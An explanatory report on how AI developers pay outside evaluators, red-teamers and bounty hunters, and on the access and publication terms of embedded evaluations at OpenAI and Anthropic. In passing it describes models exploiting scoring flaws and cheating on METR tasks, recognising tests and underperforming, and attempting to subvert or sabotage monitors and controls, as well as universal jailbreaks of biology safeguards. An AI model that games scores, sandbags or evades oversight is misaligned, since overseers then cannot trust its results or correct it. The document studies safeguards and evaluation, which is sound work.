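In July 2025 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had paid private consultants "in some instances". By November it was offering compensation to all its outside assessors. Its promise that payment does not depend on the results did not change.

The 2026 index gives a clearer idea of who accepts. It lists METR and the British and American institutes as having no financial ties to OpenAI. It lists Apollo, Irregular and SecureBio as having no governance ties, but not as having no financial ties. This suggests that all three received something of financial value, though the index doesn't specify what or how much. They are also missing from a list of evaluators with no "material commercial dependency" on OpenAI. The phrase "no financial ties" is fairly loose, because OpenAI gives API credits to any assessor that needs them, including METR.

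Google DeepMind pays outside testers for their time and says it has measures to keep payment separate from their conclusions. Anthropic and Meta did not specify their financial ties with the evaluators of their 2026 models.

The public largely has to take such promises on trust. Like Apollo's own rule on fees, they do not determine who gets the next contract.

Prices for pre-release tests are rarely public. OpenAI's statement and playbook give no amount, and neither do the companies' survey answers. Most of the sums that developers advertise are rewards for individuals, such as the $25,000 that OpenAI offered in April 2026 to the first person to defeat GPT-5.5's biology safeguards completely. An evaluator can't use that figure to work out what to charge for two weeks of a team's work. New evaluators have to negotiate without knowing what others receive, while a large developer knows what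 it has paid several evaluators.

### Reviewing the draft and publishing the findings

OpenAI recommends in its playbook that a report describe the tasks, the exact system tested, the harness, and the time and computing budget. It also asks evaluators to explain how they looked for misleading results. For instance, a model might recognise a test and underperform, or exploit a flaw in the scoring. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after people reviewed the results and METR discounted successes that came from exploiting scoring flaws.

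OpenAI qualifies these recommendations by saying that evaluators should give the details only as far as security and confidentiality concerns allow. Under its contracts, OpenAI decides what a tester may reveal about an unreleased model. It says it reviews drafts to protect confidential information and check the facts.

METR's experience suggests that OpenAI has used this power narrowly in ordinary model tests. METR and OpenAI informally understood that OpenAI would review the GPT-5.6 Sol report for secrets, not to influence its conclusions. METR said it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. After the GPT-5 evaluation, Lucas Sato of METR listed METR's redactions: details of the "assurance checklist" that OpenAI had filled in, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said the redactions did not affect the conclusions.

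But METR also warned that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. In its GPT-5.6 Sol report, METR estimated that the model could complete tasks of a length between about 11 hours and more than 270, depending on how METR treated attempts in which the model cheated. It considered none of these figures robust. METR judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, partly because of other test scores that OpenAI had shared. It was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected the model misbehaving inside the company and told METR about it. If OpenAI had kept the scores and incidents from the public, it could have blocked the conclusions that METR drew from them. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It had attached the same notice about OpenAI's approval to its report on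 an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

Findings can appear in the developer's own publications as well as in the evaluator's report. OpenAI has the final say over what goes into its system cards, but it first shows its summaries to the evaluators so they can check the facts. Google DeepMind reported that it published its own high-level summary of the outside findings on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows what the Future of Life Institute recorded for each developer in mid-2026.

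| Developer and model | Payment to testers | Outside tests finished | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Money, subsidised use or both, offered to all | After broad internal use | Free for tests of the released model; approval needed for pre-release results |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Not specified | Not specified | Testers may publish after company review and possible redaction |
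| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Pays for testers' time | Not specified | Company publishes its own summary |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Not specified | Before broad internal use | Rights not specified; company summarises Apollo's findings |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

The institute also asked whether companies had committed in advance to publish an evaluator's full, unredacted report. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not say they had. Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer now known as Z.ai, said in July 2025 that it had, but declined to name its testers.

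xAI's answers are just as hard to check. In July 2025 it said that it had commissioned no outside tests of the model in question. Later that year it said that outsiders had tested Grok 4, with helpful-only access for more than five weeks and the right to publish after a review. Those would be generous terms, especially on time. But xAI didn't name the testers, so no one can ask them whether they received such terms or what they found.

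### The dispute over confidential information

Developers want control over reports partly because a description of how a model works may help a competitor. Reuters notes that technology companies typically stop the firms they work with from sharing such information. The concern is greater when evaluators work inside the company, as in the embedded evaluations under negotiation in autumn 2026, because they see more and could take what they learn to a rival.

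Security is another reason, because every evaluator with access to a secret model is one more place someone could steal it from. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and, in a later incident, had probed its systems. The key worked only for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

Some findings would also be dangerous to publish. A detailed account of how to get past a model's biology safeguards would help the people those safeguards are meant to stop. Evaluators recognise this too. OpenAI says that the British and American institutes sometimes prefer to keep their full findings private. Apollo Research starts every new project at its highest level of secrecy and relaxes it only if someone argues for it. METR considers it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for sensitive intellectual property.

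Evaluators can accept that a developer has secrets and still object to the developer alone deciding what counts as secret. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. In a mild example, METR had to leave some details and exact wording of the assurance checklist out of its GPT-5 report. Readers could learn that OpenAI's answers had reassured METR, but they could not fully judge whether that reassurance was justified.

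A developer's review can also lead to changes beyond the removal of confidential information. In their report on the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research said they had changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, though they stood by their findings. They also said that, when drafting and redacting the report, they considered the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

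OpenAI told Reuters that it does not seek approval rights over the full text of evaluators' reports, and that evaluators may disclose whether it has made major redactions. The control it describes is narrower than the written approval in its 2025 contract extracts. Disclosing redactions helps readers see that something is missing, but they still can't tell whether it would have changed their minds.

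An evaluator can avoid OpenAI's review by testing the public model after release, since OpenAI lets evaluators publish those results without its approval. But the evaluator then doesn't get access to a version without safeguards, the model's raw reasoning, or reports of incidents inside the company. METR had all three for GPT-5.6 Sol because it agreed to the review.

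## What did the embedded evaluators of 2026 get?

In September 2026, two chief executives promised to let outsiders see much more of their companies and to interfere less with what those outsiders published. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the industry to slow how fast models improve. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, he made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan. On the same day, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would have them too.

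Altman said that the evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Amodei said that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. But OpenAI added that a developer and its evaluators should agree on scope and access before testing starts, and that the developer may protect sensitive information. These conditions are hard to reconcile with "employee-like access". A safety researcher at OpenAI who notices something odd can usually ask about it, while an outside evaluator may first have to get the agreed scope changed.

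Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the technical case for evaluators working inside the company. Outsiders have mostly tested the final checkpoint, the last saved copy of a model before release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A model that its developer uses internally could run unauthorised copies of itself or tamper with its successor's training long before any customer sees it. Much of the risk also depends on whether the company's monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to alarms. Apollo concludes that evaluators need the same level of access as employees. It had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself, but its point about timing is valid regardless of that interest.

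### The October dispute over editorial control

In the negotiations that followed, the companies asked for more control than the pledges had suggested. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. One of the people said the measures under discussion to prevent leaks included having company employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring embedded evaluators from working at more than one developer at a time.

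Both measures have drawbacks. An engineer is less likely to tell a visitor that a safeguard failed if a colleague is watching the visitor. A ban on working at two developers would be tolerable for individuals but very damaging if it covered whole organisations, because there are so few of them. Whether or not the ban was adopted, METR still reached agreements with both companies that autumn.

Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, so it may have been accurate about some. Anthropic said it had made clear in its current talks with evaluators it already knew that they controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. New evaluators would therefore work under the kind of control that Amodei had said evaluators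 should not face. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve whole reports.

Timing explains part of the disagreement. One of Reuters' sources said that by 8 October the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators had moved on, so Anthropic may have been describing a newer position than the one the sources had complained about. On 14 October METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day.

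### Anthropic's arrangements with METR, SecureBio and Faculty

Six METR employees have office space at Anthropic, company computers and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes their access as roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic employees may share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and details of its models' architecture.

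Of these exclusions, architecture is the most likely to hinder a safety assessment. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning in internal numbers and less in readable text, anyone who monitors the model by reading its reasoning would see less of it, and METR would want to know. According to Clubic, Anthropic worries that evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it generally tries to share architectural details, after an internal review, when a question requires them.

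METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides defined in advance. According to Anthropic's post, quoted in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, needed OpenAI's approval.

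In exchange, METR accepted binding confidentiality duties and an internal barrier that prevents even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects from seeing what the embedded team is doing. The barrier limits leaks, but it also prevents the team's six members from freely showing a surprising result to the colleague most likely to find a mistake in it.

METR takes no money from Anthropic for any of this work, so METR's donors pay the people investigating the company. Anthropic provides their desks and computers.

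Anthropic has set up three tiers of evaluators, and METR is the only one in the highest. SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators do narrowly defined work and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and has already published a pilot review of the previous report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information than SecureBio and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge.

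Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the current review. Starting small with a new partner is reasonable. But Anthropic alone decides which partners get these broader terms, and it will decide about SecureBio just after reading what SecureBio wrote about Anthropic's biology safeguards.

Anthropic will pay Faculty, the Accenture business it named as its first embedded evaluator. The planned work includes testing models' abilities, attacking their safeguards and checking whether they behave as intended. By mid-October, METR's team had received its access, while Anthropic said its other partnerships, including the one with Faculty, were at an early stage with more limited rights.

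Anthropic has published four conditions that an evaluator of frontier models should meet, which we can use to judge these arrangements. The evaluator needs the expertise to notice when a test has gone wrong, for example because a model is pretending to be aligned. It needs access that extends to training and safeguards. It should also be free to publish and be independent, which Clubic explains as holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally.

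METR comes close to meeting all four. SecureBio needs approval before it publishes, so it doesn't yet have the freedom that Anthropic itself lists as a requirement. Faculty is harder to judge because "depending" can be read in more than one way. Accenture is a very large company and could survive without Anthropic's testing fees, but its other business with Anthropic now includes a joint safety effort to which each company has committed at least $1 billion. Critics cited in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* compare the problem to conflicts of interest in accounting, and some conclude that only state regulation will be enough.

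Anthropic prefers to compare its evaluators with bank examiners, whom regulators station inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider can. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR in and can withdraw the good terms it offered.

### OpenAI's four pilots

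OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first embedded evaluators. All four examine models during training or internal use, stages that tests of the final checkpoint miss. In passages quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says that evaluators get some of the resources its own researchers use, "based on what each evaluation needs". These include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff.

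**Apollo Research** has the longest of the pilots for which a length is public. A team of six will spend four months investigating what Apollo calls subversion: a model's attempts to get around the measures that align or control it, or that will align or control its successors. Apollo will examine four claims:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its controls.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring such behaviour out.
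- Models have not tried it while OpenAI was using them internally.
- If a model did reason its way towards subversion, someone could detect the reasoning.

For this work OpenAI will share relevant code and datasets, along with records from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says the records include the model's available reasoning and the rewards it received. Apollo can also query checkpoints from the middle of training, so it can trace a bad behavior to the point where it first appeared and check whether the model was being rewarded for it, which would be impossible with only the finished model.

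Embedded evaluators have reason to expect that they will find problems. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) refers to earlier joint work by Apollo and OpenAI, which found that, as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour what the grader seems to reward over what the user asked for.

**Transluce** will spend six weeks on site, starting in early December, assessing how well OpenAI's internal evaluations, rather than its models, perform. It will focus on whether they detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists what it will have access to: a handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected evaluations, a large number of transcripts from past training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that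 its models are safe. Transluce may also run some of its own tests. It can ask for more access during the pilot, and will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

OpenAI will let Transluce use at least one model that exists only inside the company, but Transluce can publish results only about released models. This undercuts one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed deception in an internal model, the public would not learn about it from the report. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce describes the committee as independent and can also take disputes over access or redactions to it. The committee could act on a bad result, but outsiders would not be able to tell whether action was needed.

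**METR** will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, looking for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample checkpoints, read records of what the model did in training and testing, and see what the monitors flagged. METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the study is "less expansive" than METR's proposal for an alignment assessment, which envisaged a broad survey. METR had also asked to analyse incidents inside the company. The two have preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but have yet to settle its scope.

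**Goodfire** has a different role from the other evaluators. The firm works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, and its staff will use Goodfire's own software to watch training runs and fix unwanted behaviour. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire may make OpenAI's models safer, perhaps more directly than the others will, but that is a different job from telling the public whether the models are safe.

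The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of the three OpenAI pilots that are assessments in the ordinary sense.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | None; Anthropic provides computers and office space | No figure public | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | None, under METR's general rule |
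| Size and length | Six people | Six people, four months | Six weeks | First of two planned assessments |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about subversion | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | One training run |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams | Agreed models and periods, with training records | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts | Checkpoints, activity records and monitoring records from the run |
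| Interviews | Staff may talk as to a colleague | OpenAI picks staff; Apollo may suggest names | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | Not specified |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Under OpenAI's general protocols |
| Publication | No company veto | Two reports | One report, on released models only | Under OpenAI's general protocols |
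| Leaks and conflicts | Barrier between the team and other METR staff | Conflict disclosures, cool-off periods | Conflict disclosures, cool-off periods | Conflict disclosures, cool-off periods |

A cool-off period is a required gap between one job and another that could conflict with it. Such periods are common wherever people move between an industry and those who check it. They address the concern that an evaluator will leave OpenAI and immediately start at a competitor, but they also prevent small evaluators from using scarce specialists during the gap.

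Transluce has been the most open about money. Neither it nor its staff accept payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI pays for the computing, which can be expensive for this kind of work. Apollo generally charges a market price, so OpenAI may well be paying it, but there is no public figure for Apollo or Goodfire.

### Attestation and the choice of interviewees

Much of what an embedded evaluator can learn comes from talking to employees, who may know, for example, that a monitor was switched off for a week or that a worrying result never appeared in a report. OpenAI restricts whom Apollo can talk to and what Apollo can do with the answers.

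OpenAI selects the employees Apollo has access to, though Apollo can propose others. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an employee who isn't on the approved list can still approach the evaluators, but they must then involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI would presumably learn who had come forward, so an employee worried about something management would like to keep quiet has good reason to stay away. In its October proposal, METR asked for private interviews to avoid this problem.

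Apollo also can't freely publish what it hears from the employees it does meet. It needs either independent evidence or an attestation, which is OpenAI's formal confirmation that the information is correct. If an engineer mentions the monitor that was off for a week, Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring records it has access to. If the records show the gap, Apollo can report it, subject to the usual redactions. If they don't cover that week, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm what the engineer said. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions, but it can't tell readers about the monitor.

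OpenAI has a reasonable case for a rule like this. Employees misremember things, repeat rumours and speak about systems they don't run. A statement the company has formally confirmed is also more useful to a reader than an anonymous remark, because the company can be held to it. OpenAI may also have a legal motive to be careful about what its engineers say on the record. ITPro reports that California sued the company in the same week, and that the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control".

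OpenAI has the least reason to confirm the statements that matter most. Apollo's right to report a refusal helps only a little, because a reader can't tell whether OpenAI declined to confirm a serious failure or a garbled anecdote. Many refusals would look bad, which may be the main thing that keeps the company from refusing freely. OpenAI could instead let evaluators publish what employees told them, marked as unconfirmed, with the company's reply next to it, as newspapers routinely do.

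### The three dismissals

Shortly before announcing the pilots, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in. According to Mowshowitz, the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. He takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified.

The three have since publicly criticised the pilots. They say the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants, and that the company is retreating from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week he left he saw outside auditors bargaining with OpenAI over small improvements to their access. He asked colleagues why these conversations were happening at all, given what Altman had publicly committed to, and says nobody had a good answer.

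The three former employees may judge OpenAI harshly because they have just lost their jobs. But they know better than almost anyone else outside the company what an evaluator would need to see, and their description of the terms agrees with what Apollo and Transluce have published. Whether or not they broke a rule, the loss of their jobs is likely to affect the pilots. An OpenAI employee who meets with Apollo knows that three colleagues lost their jobs over what they told outsiders, and Mowshowitz expects this to discourage people from talking. OpenAI could reduce the problem by stating clearly in writing what employees may say to embedded evaluators. It has at least made employee discussions part of its published protocols.

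### Does scoped access fall short?

Nobody seriously claims that the pilots provide what Altman promised. Transluce says its access "is not comparable" to an employee's, and Apollo calls its project a pilot *towards* embedded evaluations. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss problems. OpenAI has presented the pilots as part of its commitments under the White House accord. They probably qualify, because the accord commits it only to working with an independent auditor or evaluator.

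OpenAI defends the narrower access by saying that evaluators get the resources their particular questions require, and that its protocols balance deep access against security and confidentiality. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, says the tools and models it is sharing are among the most sensitive its researchers use. The company also says that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to meet more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

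Limiting evaluators' access to what their question requires makes sense when the question is well defined. Transluce wants to know whether OpenAI's tests detect deception, so it needs the tests, the models and the transcripts, and would gain little from reading thousands of unrelated messages. A narrow brief also makes it easier to tell whether the evaluators answered the question. The pilots are also an improvement on earlier arrangements. No outside tester had GPT-5.5 for more than three weeks at a stretch. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site, two at first and the rest on later visits. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key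 details. If all six of Apollo's people work full-time for four months, they will put in about 500 person-days, compared with at most 18 on site in the Hugging Face investigation.

The argument is much weaker for problems that nobody thought to include in the scope. Von Arx says that employees "help you find your blind spots", and an evaluator can't list its blind spots in advance. The Hugging Face incident was one such problem. A team that had agreed to check one training run for one type of misbehaviour might have done its job perfectly and never come across it. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce and OpenAI plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027 that would partly address this, because it would cover how test results feed into decisions to release a model.

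Anthropic's agreement with METR suggests that OpenAI could offer more access than it has, despite its argument about security. Anthropic also has trade secrets and faces the same competitors, but it gave six outsiders close to an employee's access and managed the risk by excluding a few categories of information. The comparison isn't quite fair, because METR had earned some trust by reviewing several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year, and Anthropic offers this access to only one organisation. But OpenAI also knows METR well, and it still gave METR only a single training run. The hardest test of Anthropic's terms will come when METR wants to publish something damaging and Anthropic has to decide how narrowly to interpret the excluded categories.

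Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, arguing that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what is investigated, or let it set different terms for each evaluator. The article discloses that the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI. The complaint about different terms is only partly convincing, since four different jobs call for different access. The complaint about control is stronger. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, a security risk or a threat to intellectual property. It has promised not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable, but Apollo can't check that without seeing what OpenAI withheld.

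Apollo has what it calls "meta-transparency" rights, which let it publicly explain the conditions of its work, the questions it couldn't assess and the effect of any redactions. It seems to have used them early. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot in ways that might prevent a firm answer on whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. These may be the same limits Apollo had published in November. Researchers at Nightingale, Von Arx's group, also doubted that Apollo could reach a definitive finding.

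A bad result from the pilot would deserve more confidence than a good one, because three of Apollo's four claims are that something did not or does not happen. Even with narrow access, Apollo could find a clear case of a model sabotaging its monitors, and one such case would refute the claim that models have never attempted subversion in internal use. But if Apollo finds nothing in the models and periods that OpenAI agreed to, subversion could still have gone undetected there or occurred elsewhere.

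## How are red-teamers and bug hunters paid?

People who test models alone usually have to accept terms set by a developer or a recruiting company, whereas embedded evaluators belong to organisations that can bargain over theirs. Developers pay individual testers in four main ways: a fee for their time, contract work through a data vendor, a bounty for each valid flaw, or a contest prize. Some people test without pay.

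Hourly pay and bounties differ most in who bears the cost when a search finds nothing. A developer that hires a chemist for 20 hours pays for that time even if the chemist finds no problems. Under a bounty, the chemist would earn nothing for the same work.

### Fees for time

OpenAI recruited about 50 outside experts to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. The Financial Times (2023) spoke to more than a dozen of them, including academics, teachers, lawyers and security researchers. Each spent 10 to 40 hours on the model over several months, and most of those interviewed earned about $100 an hour, or $1,000 to $4,000 in total. If OpenAI paid all 50 at that rate, it spent between $50,000 and $200,000 on their time.

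Paying testers for their time suits questions with no clear winning answer. *From Google To Nvidia, Tech Giants Have Hired Hackers To Break AI* (Shrivastava, 2023) describes how OpenAI hired Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Kenya, to test GPT-3.5 and later GPT-4 for stereotypes about Africans and Muslims. OpenAI needed Gollo's judgement, which is simplest to buy by the hour because it would be hard to write a rule for which stereotypes deserve a reward and how large the reward should be.

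Later in 2023, OpenAI set up a standing pool of such experts, the Red Teaming Network. It looked for people in fields from chemistry to child safety and didn't require experience with AI. OpenAI pays members for taking part in projects, but not for belonging to the network. It picks the members for each project and told applicants not to expect to test every new model. The commitment could be as little as five to ten hours a year. OpenAI has not said what the network pays, but at the GPT-4 rate those hours would bring in $500 to $1,000.

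Members of the network can still publish their own research, but their work for OpenAI falls under non-disclosure agreements and may stay confidential indefinitely. At a 2024 workshop on outside testing, OpenAI's Lama Ahmad described the network as the part of the company's outside testing that looks for new kinds of risk, according to Freedom to Tinker, a blog run from Princeton.

A tester paid by the hour can spend an afternoon on a doubtful lead, or report that a model behaved well, without losing money. But a lazy search pays the same as a careful one, so the developer has to judge the work from the reports. The wish to be invited back probably puts little pressure on a professor who earns $1,000 a year from red-teaming, and more on someone who lives on it.

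### Contract work through data vendors

People who make a living from red-teaming often work through a data vendor, a company that recruits workers to produce and check material for AI developers. Job advertisements from one vendor, Mercor in San Francisco, give the best public view of current rates. Mercor's *AI Security Analyst Remote $111/hr* (2026), posted in March, offers red-teamers in the United States, Britain and Canada $50 to $111 an hour. Its undated *AI Safety Red Teamer* offers $70 to $84 an hour and is open to people in the United States and across Europe. In August, Mercor's *information technology (IT) analyst* (2026) offered $48 to $62 an hour to safety testers who speak English and Swedish. That advertisement appeared on a Canadian government job site, so the dollars may be Canadian.

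Most of these rates are below the $100 an hour that GPT-4's testers reported in 2023, even before adjusting for inflation. The comparison is rough because the GPT-4 testers were mostly established professionals. The rates are also only what one vendor offered, and people may have earned different amounts. What Mercor charges developers isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how much of it reaches the tester.

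Vendor contracts can be much closer to a full-time job than the Red Teaming Network is. Mercor's *LLM Red Team Specialist* role is about 35 hours a week. But the work may not last. Mercor has closed its *AI Red-Teamer* advertisement and now directs people to a pool that stays open whether or not there is work that week, and it says new projects start on short notice. Red-teamers on hourly contracts are paid even when the model resists their attacks, but they risk having no project to work on.

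Vendors also ask for more standardized work. The March advertisement asks red-teamers to annotate failures and classify vulnerabilities by following set taxonomies and playbooks. The developer can then count, compare and train on the results, but testers have less reason to spend a day on something that fits none of the categories.

Some of this material is disturbing, and a red-teamer has to provoke it as well as read it. Gollo, for example, got ChatGPT to produce a list of ways to kill a Nigerian. An expert who spends 20 hours on such work over several months has time to recover between sessions, while a contractor may do it for 35 hours a week. According to Mercor's *AI Red Teamer*, pay varies with the project, the customer and the category of content. That could mean higher pay for more disturbing material, or only for scarce expertise.

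There is little public evidence on how red-teaming affects the people who do it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse and colleagues, 2025) argues that playing a malicious user can itself harm a tester's mental health, and looks to actors and conflict photographers for ways to cope. The argument rests largely on parallels with other professions. The best-known reporting on harm is about a related job, data labelling. In January 2023 Time magazine reported that workers in Kenya, employed by the outsourcing firm Sama, had been paid less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI, and that some said the work had scarred them. They were labelling existing text, so their experience shows that long exposure can cause harm, but not how common such harm is among red-teamers.

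### Bounties

For its first three years, OpenAI's bug bounty paid for ordinary security flaws, such as a way into another user's account. Under its earlier rules, OpenAI paid nothing for problems with the model's behaviour, apart from rare rewards for academic research. It did promise not to pursue people who studied such problems within the rules. By March 2026 the programme had rewarded 409 security flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*.

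That month OpenAI added its Safety Bug Bounty, which pays for reports of some kinds of misuse that don't count as security flaws. The table compares it with the company's other programmes and those of Anthropic and Google.

| Programme | What earns the top award | Top award | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | A severe, consistently reproducible safety problem, with suggested fixes | $7,500 | Public |
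| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | An exceptional critical security flaw | $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses | Public |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | A universal jailbreak that defeats the biology safeguards | $50,000 | Accepted applicants |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | A new universal jailbreak that yields detailed biological information | $35,000 | Accepted applicants |
| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program | An attack that changes a victim's account or data in a main product | $20,000, or $30,000 for an outstanding report | Public |

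A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden questions, whereas an ordinary jailbreak may work for only one.

The top award in OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, which adds that OpenAI decides the amounts at its own discretion. OpenAI's top base award for a security flaw is more than 13 times as large. The gap widened in November, when OpenAI raised its security awards. The midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). Competition from criminals could explain the gap, even if OpenAI doesn't care less about safety. Criminals will pay for a way into other people's accounts, so a company has to compete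 with them for the report, but few would bid for proof that an AI agent sometimes does something harmful on its own. Still, the gap gives skilled researchers a strong financial reason to hunt for security flaws instead of safety problems.

The largest advertised sums are also poor guides to what people earn. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* notes that the $172,000 is OpenAI's example of a possible reward, and that the company has not said it ever paid that much. In another example, the reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click rises from $6,500 to $51,577.

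Running a bounty also means reading the reports it brings in. The curl project, which maintains a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, ended its bounty in January 2026 after a flood of unreliable reports, some of them written with AI. OpenAI now pays 15% more for reports that include a reliable demonstration of the flaw, which makes them quicker to check. Clubic notes that OpenAI doesn't present the bonus as a response to problems like curl's.

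#### Jailbreaks and the limits of a bounty

Google's AI bounty excludes jailbreaks and alignment problems. In SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the company says it doesn't think a bounty is the right format for problems with a model's content. It wants people to report these through the product, so that its staff can see the model and context involved. Google had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products by the time it launched the programme. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* puts the maximum reward at $30,000.

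Google has a point about the format. A security flaw is usually either there or not, and engineers can fix it and confirm the fix. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence told the 2024 workshop that AI systems are harder to test than ordinary software because they behave probabilistically and because their harms are difficult to trace to the mechanism that caused them. If a model gives a bad answer one time in thirty, a company could struggle to decide whether that deserves a reward.

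OpenAI and Anthropic get around this by defining success narrowly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required a single prompt that would get the model to answer five set questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. Only the first full success would earn the $25,000, though OpenAI could give smaller awards for partial ones. In July OpenAI (2026) doubled the award and made the programme permanent. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) also uses a fixed set of biological questions, but pays for each new universal jailbreak, on a sliding scale based on how detailed and accurate the answers are.

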